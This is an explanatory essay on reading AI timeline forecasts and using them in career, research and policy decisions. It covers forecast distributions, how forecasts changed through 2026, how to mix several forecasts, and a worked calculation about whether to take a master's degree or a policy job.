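# Using AI timeline forecasts to make decisions about careers, research, funding and policy

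## What a timeline forecast says and what else a decision needs

An AI timeline forecast is a set of probabilities that artificial intelligence will reach a milestone by given dates. The milestone is a stated level of ability or a stated effect on the world. Some forecasters choose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work. Others choose transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation drastically, for example by doubling the pace of technological progress, or something narrower, such as the full automation of programming. The forecasters include academics, company leaders, small specialist groups and the crowds on prediction sites. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes the main methods: surveys of experts,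 prediction markets, models that project from computing power, extrapolation of measured trends, and written scenarios.

People use these forecasts to plan because useful actions take time to have an effect, called their lead time, and the milestone may arrive first. A student who begins a five-year doctorate is betting that the skills will still matter in five years, even if the student never estimates the odds. A ministry drafting a law that will take three years to come into force is making the same kind of bet.

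### A curve over dates

A timeline forecast gives the probability, F(t), that a milestone has arrived by date t. The median is the date when F(t) reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date when F(t) is 10% to the date when it is 90%, so the forecaster sees a 20% chance that the milestone falls outside it. The peak is the most likely year, the one in which F(t) rises most. The peak and the median coincide when the distribution is symmetrical with a single peak, but distributions for AI milestones are rarely symmetrical.

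In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading figure among those who expect early arrival, published a much-discussed probability curve for when AI will equal or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, gives its main features. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo put only 27% on the milestone arriving by then, so he thought it would probably not arrive by the single most likely year. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050, extending three or four years before the median and about twenty or more after it.

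This right-hand tail is long partly because the milestone cannot arrive before today but can always arrive later. The rest of the tail comes from extrapolating exponential growth. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, illustrates this with a simple model. Its milestone is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assume that u − 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. Then u − 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028.

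If the doubling time is half the assumed figure, or two and a half months, the milestone arrives about 11 months sooner, in the summer of 2027. If it is twice the assumed figure, or ten months, the milestone arrives 21 months later, in early 2030. Doubling the figure therefore shifts the date about twice as far as halving it. Both dates assume that the trend doesn't break down. Eli Lifland, who allowed for such possibilities, gave the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

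### Why one year will not do

Ord divides Kokotajlo's January curve by US presidential term, which is useful for anyone whose plans depend on who governs. The right-hand column of the table below adds the remaining probabilities, recalculated as if the milestone had not been reached by January 2029 and the passage of time were the only new evidence.

| Period | Chance as of early 2026 | Chance if not reached by January 2029 |
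|---|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% | none |
| Next term (2029–2033) | 35% | 49% |
| The term after (2033–2037) | 13% | 18% |
| Later | 24% | 33% |

A planner who picked the most likely term and acted as if it were certain would be wrong about two times in three. They would have no protection against arrival before 2029, and no use for the extra years if it came after 2037.

The right-hand column shows how a median can move later without the forecaster changing his mind. Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 72% chance that January 2029 would pass without the milestone. If it did, his median would move from the end of 2030 to early 2033, which would look like backtracking to a newspaper reader.

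*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a widely read scenario, depicted superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When Kokotajlo gave a new median in the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers reported that the forecast had slipped. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replied that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind, in one case Kokotajlo's new median. His most likely year had moved by about a year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. Both had moved later, but by less than the gap between his old most likely year and his new median.

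Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved quickly the other way. His median for full coding automation went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it was November 2027. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, then estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) with a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. In January, Kokotajlo had given only a 10% chance that it would arrive by some point in 2027. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the November one assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the group had not been clear about that assumption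 before August. Most of the change is still real, so the January curve is now useful as an example of a forecast's shape, not as Kokotajlo's current opinion.

Tadepalli (2026) did not follow, arguing in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and leaves open whether expert-level ability in every other field comes soon after. That seems right as far as it goes, and is a reason to keep a good deal of probability on later dates. Even the highest figure in the November range leaves a 35% chance of arrival in 2028 or after, which is far too much for a planner to ignore.

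Sarma and colleagues point out that timeline forecasting has almost no track record, because the milestones that matter have not happened yet. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of shorter-range predictions and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected too little progress. Individual forecasters also change their estimates a great deal. By the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. Anyone who planned a career around his median would have had to redo the plan several times.

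### From a forecast to a decision

Even the best possible forecast does not settle what anyone should do. Sarma and colleagues write that a decision also depends on the decision-maker's values and objectives, feasible options, tolerance for risk, and financial, political and institutional constraints. They conclude that two people who accept identical forecasts may reach different decisions. An estimate of what each option would achieve at each arrival date also belongs on their list, and it depends heavily on lead times.

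Ord uses the example of writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact, including planning, getting a contract, writing, publication and a year or more for people to read it. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book has roughly an 80% chance of being in time. On Kokotajlo's January curve, which is for a somewhat different milestone, the chance is about 50%. Ord thought for some years that there was no time for another book, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. The decision also depends on whether the book would be any good and what else he could do with the time, which neither probability measures.

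Ines and Tomas, two invented people, both accept Kokotajlo's curve in January 2026, and each has a place on a five-year doctoral programme. Both rate the doctorate's value to the work they care about at 9 out of 10 if they finish before the milestone and 1 if they do not, which at even odds averages 5. Ines is an experienced engineer with an offer from a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. She could start next month, and she rates the job at 6 whenever the milestone comes. Tomas is a biologist with no offer. His alternative is to study on his own in the evenings, which he rates at 1 if the milestone comes early and 3 if it comes late, an average of 2. Ines takes the job and Tomas takes the doctorate. Both choose correctly, even though they accept the same forecast, because their alternatives differ. If Tomas had Ines's offer, he might still prefer an even chance of 9 or 1 to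 a certain 6. The forecast could not show that he was wrong, because that preference depends on how much risk he is willing to take.

One mistake is to read a forecast as an instruction, for example by concluding from the date alone that because AGI will arrive by 2030, one should leave university or ban something. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote in *AI 2027* that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation", but some readers have missed this. In November, Lifland and colleagues did use their forecast to argue for a pause in frontier AI development, but they added the premises that argument needs. They think that companies are not on track to make an automated AI researcher safe, and that China could probably steal the method for building one. A reader who accepts the date but rejects those premises might want to speed up AI development instead.

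People with different forecasts can also want similar things. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo spoke with Ege Erdil, a researcher known for expecting later arrival. Kokotajlo put the probability of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. They agreed that either number was high enough to require a serious plan.

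The opposite error is to use the uncertainty as a reason to carry on as planned. Ord expects government ministers in particular to do this. An expert explains that the credible dates run from next year to the middle of the century, and the minister picks the one that suits the existing programme, since nobody can disprove it. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and changes nothing, because the experts also find it credible that it will not. Waiting until the experts agree is a more respectable version of the same error. They will probably disagree until the milestone is close, when it will be too late for any option with a long lead time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail without a fallback should the crucial events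 come later.

Sarma and colleagues go further and want planners to stop debating precise probabilities. They note that defence staffs prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This is good advice for a government that can prepare for many things at once, but it is less help to people with one career or one budget, who need at least rough odds. Ines, for example, can take the job or the doctorate but not both. If she had put the chance of finishing in time at 80%, the doctorate would have averaged 7.4 and she should have taken it.

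A planner first chooses the milestone that matters to the decision and the forecasts to use for it, then calculates how the options compare across the possible arrival dates. The planner next considers whether to give early or late arrival more weight than its probability, because effort may do more good in one case than in the other. The remaining steps are to ask whether a better forecast would change the choice and to decide what to do if the forecast turns out wrong. Which steps are hardest differs between careers, research projects, spending and public policy, largely because their lead times differ. In all of them, the planner also has to remember that other people are reading the same forecasts and acting on them.

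## Choosing the event and the forecasts to plan by

A planner should use forecasts of the event that would change the value of their options. They can find it by imagining that an event happened tomorrow and asking which options would become more or less valuable. Tomas, the biologist with the doctoral place, would lose little if one AI company automated all its programming, but a great deal if AI could do a biologist's research better than he could. Many of the most detailed forecasts concern programming or AI research, so he would have to estimate for himself how much later biology would follow.

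### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three things a forecast may be about. Technical capability means that some AI system can do the work, deployment means that organisations use it, and societal transformation means that its use has changed how society runs. A team that protects a company's secrets from AI-run break-ins has to be ready for the first capable system, even if only one laboratory has it. A labour ministry planning retraining needs a forecast of deployment, because workers lose jobs to AI only after employers start using it.

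In his essay for Forethought, Ord plans around the arrival of transformative AI. His examples of the threshold are AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress, AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. He chooses this threshold because events of that size would probably disrupt any plan that had not yet produced results.

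AI can gain capabilities well before they are widely used. Todd notes that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics but had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment. Expectations also depend on which capability one asks about. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and over half.

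*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known gap between two milestones. In its October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, the median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor". AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defines the first as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

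Much of the 69-year difference probably comes from how people react to the words "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to deployment, which they think full automation requires, but both definitions are about what would be feasible. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The difference is therefore a poor estimate of how long deployment takes, but it is a good reason to be careful about wording. Sarma and colleagues also report that, even for a single milestone, answers can differ by 10 to 15 years depending on whether people are asked for the year by which the event has a given probability or for its probability by a given year.

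AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two milestones and recommends quoting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a median. All these forecasts are now out of date. The researchers answered before most of the progress described here, and the two medians had already moved 13 and 48 years closer since the 2022 survey.

An odd definition is still better than none. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". In a Korean blog post, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) objects that Benaich gave no definition, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction. Benaich does score his predictions every year, and counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

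Ord compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan to walk through it, but once the mist begins to thicken, they cannot agree on whether they are inside. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that existing AI already counted as AGI. Now that people can disagree about whether AGI has arrived, a planner does better with a narrower event that somebody could check, such as "my employer stops hiring junior analysts".

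### When the important decisions fall

Someone who wants to influence how AI turns out may not need to forecast when AI will reach a given capability. *Timelines to what?*, a post on a blog of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, proposes asking instead when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The answer is a distribution of decision importance, which is the share of consequential choices that falls in each period.

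An AI milestone is not a deadline, because important choices come both before and after it. Companies and governments have probably made some of these choices already, and they will make others shortly before or after AI becomes able to cause human extinction. If humanity survives that period, it will still have to decide how to use AI's capabilities.

The figures in the post come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher to whom its author largely defers. The author reads Greenblatt's forecast as giving a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The halfway point for importance is therefore around the end of 2034, nearly four years after the median date for automation.

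The chance that automation arrives before a given date can differ from the share of important decisions that fall before that date. Suppose automation has a 25% chance of arriving before 2029, and that half of the important decisions fall before 2029 if it does, but only 3% if it doesn't. The expected share before 2029 is then 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 3%, or about 15%. The 50% and the 3% are invented, but anyone who wants to turn a capability forecast into an estimate of when the important decisions will fall has to supply numbers like them.

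Planning by decision importance instead of a capability date can change a choice. In the post's example, a master's degree looks better under this approach, though it no longer does once you also account for leverage, which is how much good a given effort does in each period.

Nobody will ever be able to score an estimate of decision importance the way they can score a capability forecast. Greenblatt's estimate that 40% of the importance falls after 2036 combines a guess about dates with a judgement about which choices matter. A reader who thinks the first company to automate AI research will determine the outcome would put nearly all the importance within a year or two of that event. Decision importance is also no use to a translator who wants to know how long the trade will pay, because that requires a deployment date.

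### The forecasts available in late 2026

The newest detailed forecast from individuals is by Lifland and colleagues, dated 10 November. Besides the 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028, they forecast an earlier milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. This is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

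The newest expert panel expects AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), held between 20 April and 11 May. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

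The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

The experts' median of 2050 assumes that the event happens this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives about a 20% chance of the event by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median in the late 2050s. This estimate is approximate because it multiplies the medians of separate answers, but it is much closer to the experts' view than 2050.

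Forecasting platforms fall in between. Ord notes that over a five-year period, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI shrank from about 50 years away to about five. Metaculus has several AGI questions, each with its own tests. In December 2025, the forecast for the easiest, "weakly general AI", was October 2027. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, found that the central estimates of prediction markets were in the 2030s. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed forecasts and likely obstacles up to November 2025 and reached a similar range.

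| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Ord | Early 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Metaculus | December 2025 | "Weakly general AI" | October 2027 |
| Negele and colleagues | November 2025 | AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030–2040, possibly earlier |
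| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Spring 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel would judge it | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. The milestone in the first row is, if anything, harder to reach than the one in the last row, although the last also requires a commercial product and a majority vote. Yet Lifland and colleagues give the first milestone at least a 35% chance before 2028, while the expert panel gives the last about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel answered six months earlier, before METR's report on Anthropic, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The forecasters also disagree about what will happen, so a planner has to decide how much to trust each of them.

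### How recent forecasts turned out

The table gives some of the shorter-range forecasts that Todd scored in October.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: median about 2054 | September 2026 |
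| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Todd expected faster progress than most, but still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

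The panel's organisers found the same bias in their own data. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. The panel's forecasts have changed only a little since then. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

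AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* looks back at a survey of forecasts for 2025. The respondents were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their median forecast for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, so they expected it to arrive early, and "almost everyone" does not include them.

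The scenario *AI 2027* erred slightly in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The scenario was published in April 2025 and expected AI to go from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, counting from publication, that period would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The scenario was too cautious about revenue, since it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

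This record is a reason to move a slow group's capability dates earlier. Experts whose forecasts for a programming test were about five years off may well be too late on AGI, for the same reasons. It is hard to say how much earlier the dates should be, because the misses are not independent. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many forecasters, including Todd, guessed somewhere between that trend and the older, slower one. The faster trend continued, so several of their forecasts were wrong for largely the same reason.

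Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so the record gives much less reason to bring forward dates for deployment or social change. Tadepalli notes that people who expect late arrival often think AI will automate AI research and then be held back by the need to collect data in other fields. Eighteen months of benchmark scores do not test that prediction. A planner can reasonably shift the expert panel's curve earlier and still keep its long tail.

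### Combining several forecasts

Ord argues that lasting disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone with a broad distribution. To hold a narrow one, a forecaster must think that equally able colleagues are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although equals do so about half the time. Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the distributions that three disagreeing experts, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra, gave in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

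A mixture is a weighted average of the forecasts' probabilities for each date: F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …, where the weights add up to 1. The table shows an invented example in which three forecasters predict the same milestone.

| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Ben | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Chloe | 5% | 15% | 35% |
| Equal mixture of the three | 25% | 45% | 65% |
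| Same, after adding two people who copy Anna | 35% | 57% | 75% |

The equal mixture has its median around the end of 2034, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2028 and a 35% chance of arrival after 2040. Averaging the three medians would give only a single year and leave out these probabilities.

In the bottom row, two more people publish forecasts, but they have simply adopted Anna's. Giving all five forecasts equal weight raises the chance of arrival by 2028 from 25% to 35% and moves the median from late 2034 to the autumn of 2031, though the planner has learned nothing new about AI. Treating Anna and her followers as one source, and having them share her third of the weight, corrects this. If someone has copied only partly, the planner can work out that person's own view and put it into the mixture. For example, if Dev gives half the weight to Anna's 50% and half to his own view, and publishes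 40%, his own view must be 30%.

Real forecasters copy one another in much this way. In August, Kokotajlo read surveys of Anthropic's staff as suggesting that the speed-up from AI coding tools was doubling about every 3.6 months. Lifland and colleagues explain that he used five months instead, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. *Timelines to what?* also relies on Greenblatt. Anyone who averaged the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland, Greenblatt and that post would count Greenblatt's views once directly, again through the post and in part through Kokotajlo.

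Forecasters who work independently can still rely on the same source. The main recent case is METR's November report on Anthropic, which *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports moved many people towards earlier dates. METR estimated a speed-up of 2 times, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues call the report their biggest single source. They support it with several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One uses staff's own reports of how much AI helps them, and another uses Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated. The methods are different, but much of the evidence comes from one company. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.3 than 2, several of the resulting dates will be too early for the same reason.

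The forecasts in a mixture also have to be about the same event under the same assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown in their 35–65% range. If a planner uses the midpoint, 50%, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown big enough to push the milestone past 2027, they would mix in 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

Equal weights are a sensible default for sources that really are separate. Todd's results justify departing from them somewhat, by giving superforecasters less weight on when AI will reach a given capability than on how it will affect the economy.

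### Acting on a flawed model

A mixture still needs a weight for each model, and some critics would give certain models zero weight. In 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal published a critique of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*. The model extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and assigned some probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling of that length takes less time than the one before.

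If the length of tasks AI can do first doubles in five months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then infinitely many doublings take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months. AI would reach tasks of unlimited length in just over four years, whether it started from tasks of one minute or one day. titotal thought this curve was unjustified, and said that physicists take a model seriously only if it has a strong conceptual basis or fits existing data. titotal was more concerned that people were basing serious life decisions on a poor model, and advised choosing plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoiding steps that could do serious harm if the forecast is wrong.

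The forecasters have since accepted some of the technical points. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revision published that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI along the way. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their reliance on task length had "huge weaknesses", because it was unclear what length would amount to full automation and different views on superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. The old model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, because he allowed for mistakes he had not found.

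A defender of acting on such forecasts, who works on AI governance, accepted most of the technical critique but disputed the advice. The defender argued that people who decline to act on a flawed model are betting on another one, usually unstated, such as the rule that it is best to stay in one's present job. In the defender's view, most people react too little to AI, and the steps some have taken because of *AI 2027* are moderate hedges. For example, a good student who leaves university to work for an AI safety group will be fine if AI comes late. In policy work, there may be no plan that suits every date. It is better to work with the present administration at once if AI comes early and to spend years building expertise if it comes late, and a compromise may do badly in both cases.

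The defender is right that there is no neutral choice, but that does not justify trusting the probabilities from a flawed model. Some of the hedges are also harder to undo than the reply suggests. One of its examples is putting off having children, but people cannot put it off indefinitely and still have them.

A planner can include the model at a reduced weight, then check whether leaving it out would change the decision. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance of arrival by 2029 and everything else suggests 20%. Giving the model a quarter of the weight produces a combined estimate of 30%. If the planner would make the same choice at 20% and at 30%, the dispute over the model doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the decision depends on the model, and the planner should read titotal's critique before acting.

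## Calculating a choice from a range of dates

A planner with a forecast can compare options by splitting the future into periods and estimating what each option would achieve in each one. The planner multiplies each estimate by how much the period counts and adds up the results:

Vᵢ = w₁aᵢ₁ + w₂aᵢ₂ + … + wₙaᵢₙ, where wₜ = pₜ × Lₜ

Here i is an option, such as taking a job, and t numbers the periods from 1 to n. Vᵢ is the option's total score, and the planner chooses the option with the highest score. aᵢₜ is what the option achieves in period t, and wₜ is the weight of that period, which is pₜ multiplied by Lₜ. pₜ is either the probability that the milestone arrives in period t or the share of decision importance that falls in it, and its values over all periods add up to 1. Lₜ is leverage, or how much good a given effort does in that period compared with a reference period whose leverage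 is 1. A planner who sees no reason to favour any period sets every Lₜ to 1.

The meaning of aᵢₜ depends on what pₜ measures. If pₜ is a probability of arrival, aᵢₜ is everything the option achieves if the milestone arrives in period t, including what it achieved in earlier periods. If pₜ is a share of decision importance, aᵢₜ is how effective the person is during that period. People who mix the two can easily count the forecast twice, for example by weighting each period by its decision importance and then also marking down later years because AI may have arrived by then.

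Using leverage figures can also cause double counting. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy given an arrival date, which already includes aᵢₜ. Anyone using a figure based on that definition should multiply it only by the probability of that date.

### A two-year master's degree

*Timelines to what?* applies the method to someone choosing between a master's degree in public policy and an entry-level policy job. The degree runs from January 2027 to December 2028. It makes the graduate 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036, when the rest of the CV matters more and the advantage disappears. Nothing else changes the person's effectiveness. One unit is what the person would achieve in a year of the job without the degree.

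Suppose the median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033 and the person treats it as a deadline. Starting the job in January 2027 gives seven years of work, or 7 units. Studying first leaves five years at 1.4 units each, which is also 7 units.

That tie holds only if AI arrives at the end of 2033. The table shows the totals for other arrival dates, counting work up to the end of 2036. It also includes two invented forecasts.

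| Transformative AI arrives | Job | Degree | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | 2 | 0 | 15% | 30% |
| End of 2030 | 4 | 2.8 | 20% | 5% |
| End of 2033 | 7 | 7 | 15% | 15% |
| End of 2036 or later | 10 | 11.2 | 50% | 50% |

Both forecasts have their median at the end of 2033, but the degree wins on forecast A, by 7.21 units to 7.15, while the job wins on forecast B, by 6.85 to 6.79. The median alone therefore cannot determine which option is better. When *Timelines to what?* replaces the deadline with a full distribution, the degree "barely wins" there too.

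Statisticians call the general problem the flaw of averages. *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) gives the example of a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic because monthly demand averages 5,000. In a slow month some of the stock spoils, and in a busy month the company can't sell more than 5,000, so its average sales are below 5,000. Similarly, the degree can beat the job by at most 1.2 units, however late AI arrives, but it loses by 2 units if AI arrives at the end of 2028.

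The post then replaces arrival probabilities with decision importance, using the shares Ryan Greenblatt endorsed, and finally adds leverage. The periods change in 2029 and after 2036 because that is when the degree starts and stops making a difference.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Job | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
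| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Later | 40% | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

If leverage is left out, the job scores 1.00 and the degree scores 0.25 × 1.4 + 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.40 × 1 = 1.03, which is 3% higher.

With leverage, the weights become 0.45, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.133. They add up to 1.033, and dividing each by that total gives shares of 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The job still scores 1.00, but the degree now scores 0.74, so studying first would reduce the person's impact by about a quarter. The post's author, who is on leave from a master's degree, writes that they probably won't go back.

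### The break-even point

The degree makes the person 40% more effective in the two periods that hold 45% of decision importance, a gain of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. But the person achieves nothing in the period that holds 15%, a loss of 0.15 × ℓ, where ℓ is the leverage of work before 2029 relative to work in 2029–2036. The gain and loss are equal when ℓ = 0.18 ÷ 0.15 = 1.2, and the degree is the worse option if ℓ is higher. The leverage of one-third for the years after 2036 doesn't affect the choice, because both options score the same in that period.

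The choice therefore depends on whether a year's work before 2029 does more than 1.2 times as much good as a year's work afterwards. The post uses a ratio of 3, which its author got by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024. The author says the multipliers may be totally wrong, and finds the arguments for higher and lower ratios about equally good.

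Forethought's estimates show how hard it would be to do better. Its two authors tried to estimate just one part of leverage, how good the future would be if humanity kept control of AI. They put it 30–50% higher if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if that happens by 2027, but added that on a different day they could easily have ranked early arrival highest. The uncertainty in this one part is already larger than the gap between equal leverage and the break-even point, so the decision about the degree depends on the least certain number in the calculation.

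At a leverage of 3, the degree becomes the better choice only if another input changes a lot. The degree would have to double the person's yearly effectiveness instead of raising it by 40%, or the student would have to achieve 60% as much while studying as they would have in the job. At equal leverage, the degree's lead is so small that a slight change could remove it. If two years in the job made the person 10% more effective from 2029 to 2036, the degree's gain would shrink from 0.18 to 0.135, which is less than the 0.15 lost while studying.

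Forecasts also change. Early in 2025, Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2029. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, he wrote that very early arrival now looked roughly half as likely. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised the figure from about 15% to a little under 30% and called his guesses unstable.

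The next table shows how such changes affect the break-even point. It reuses the invented shares of important decisions before 2029: 50% if automation comes by then and 3% if it doesn't. The rest of the importance keeps the same proportions as in Greenblatt's distribution.

| Chance of full automation before 2029 | Importance before 2029 | Degree loses if early leverage exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 1.9 |
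| 25% | 15% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 17% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 27% | 0.6 |

Someone who accepts a leverage of 3 should take the job on every row. Someone who thinks leverage is equal should take the degree on the first two rows, have no strong preference on the third, and take the job on the last. Anyone who puts the chance of automation before 2029 at 50% or more should choose this degree only if they have a strong reason to favour later work.

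A planner who is unsure of the leverage can average the possible values, but the answer can depend on which period's value is fixed at 1. Suppose early work is equally likely to be 3 times or half as valuable as later work. If a later year is worth 1, an early year is worth 1.75 on average, which is above the break-even value of 1.2 and favours the job. If an early year is worth 1 instead, a later year is worth either one-third or 2, an average of 1.17. The degree's gain is then 0.18 × 1.17 = 0.21, which exceeds the loss of 0.15 and favours the degree. To avoid this contradiction, the planner has to express the value of both periods in an outside unit, such as the reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, before averaging.

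### A project that may come too late

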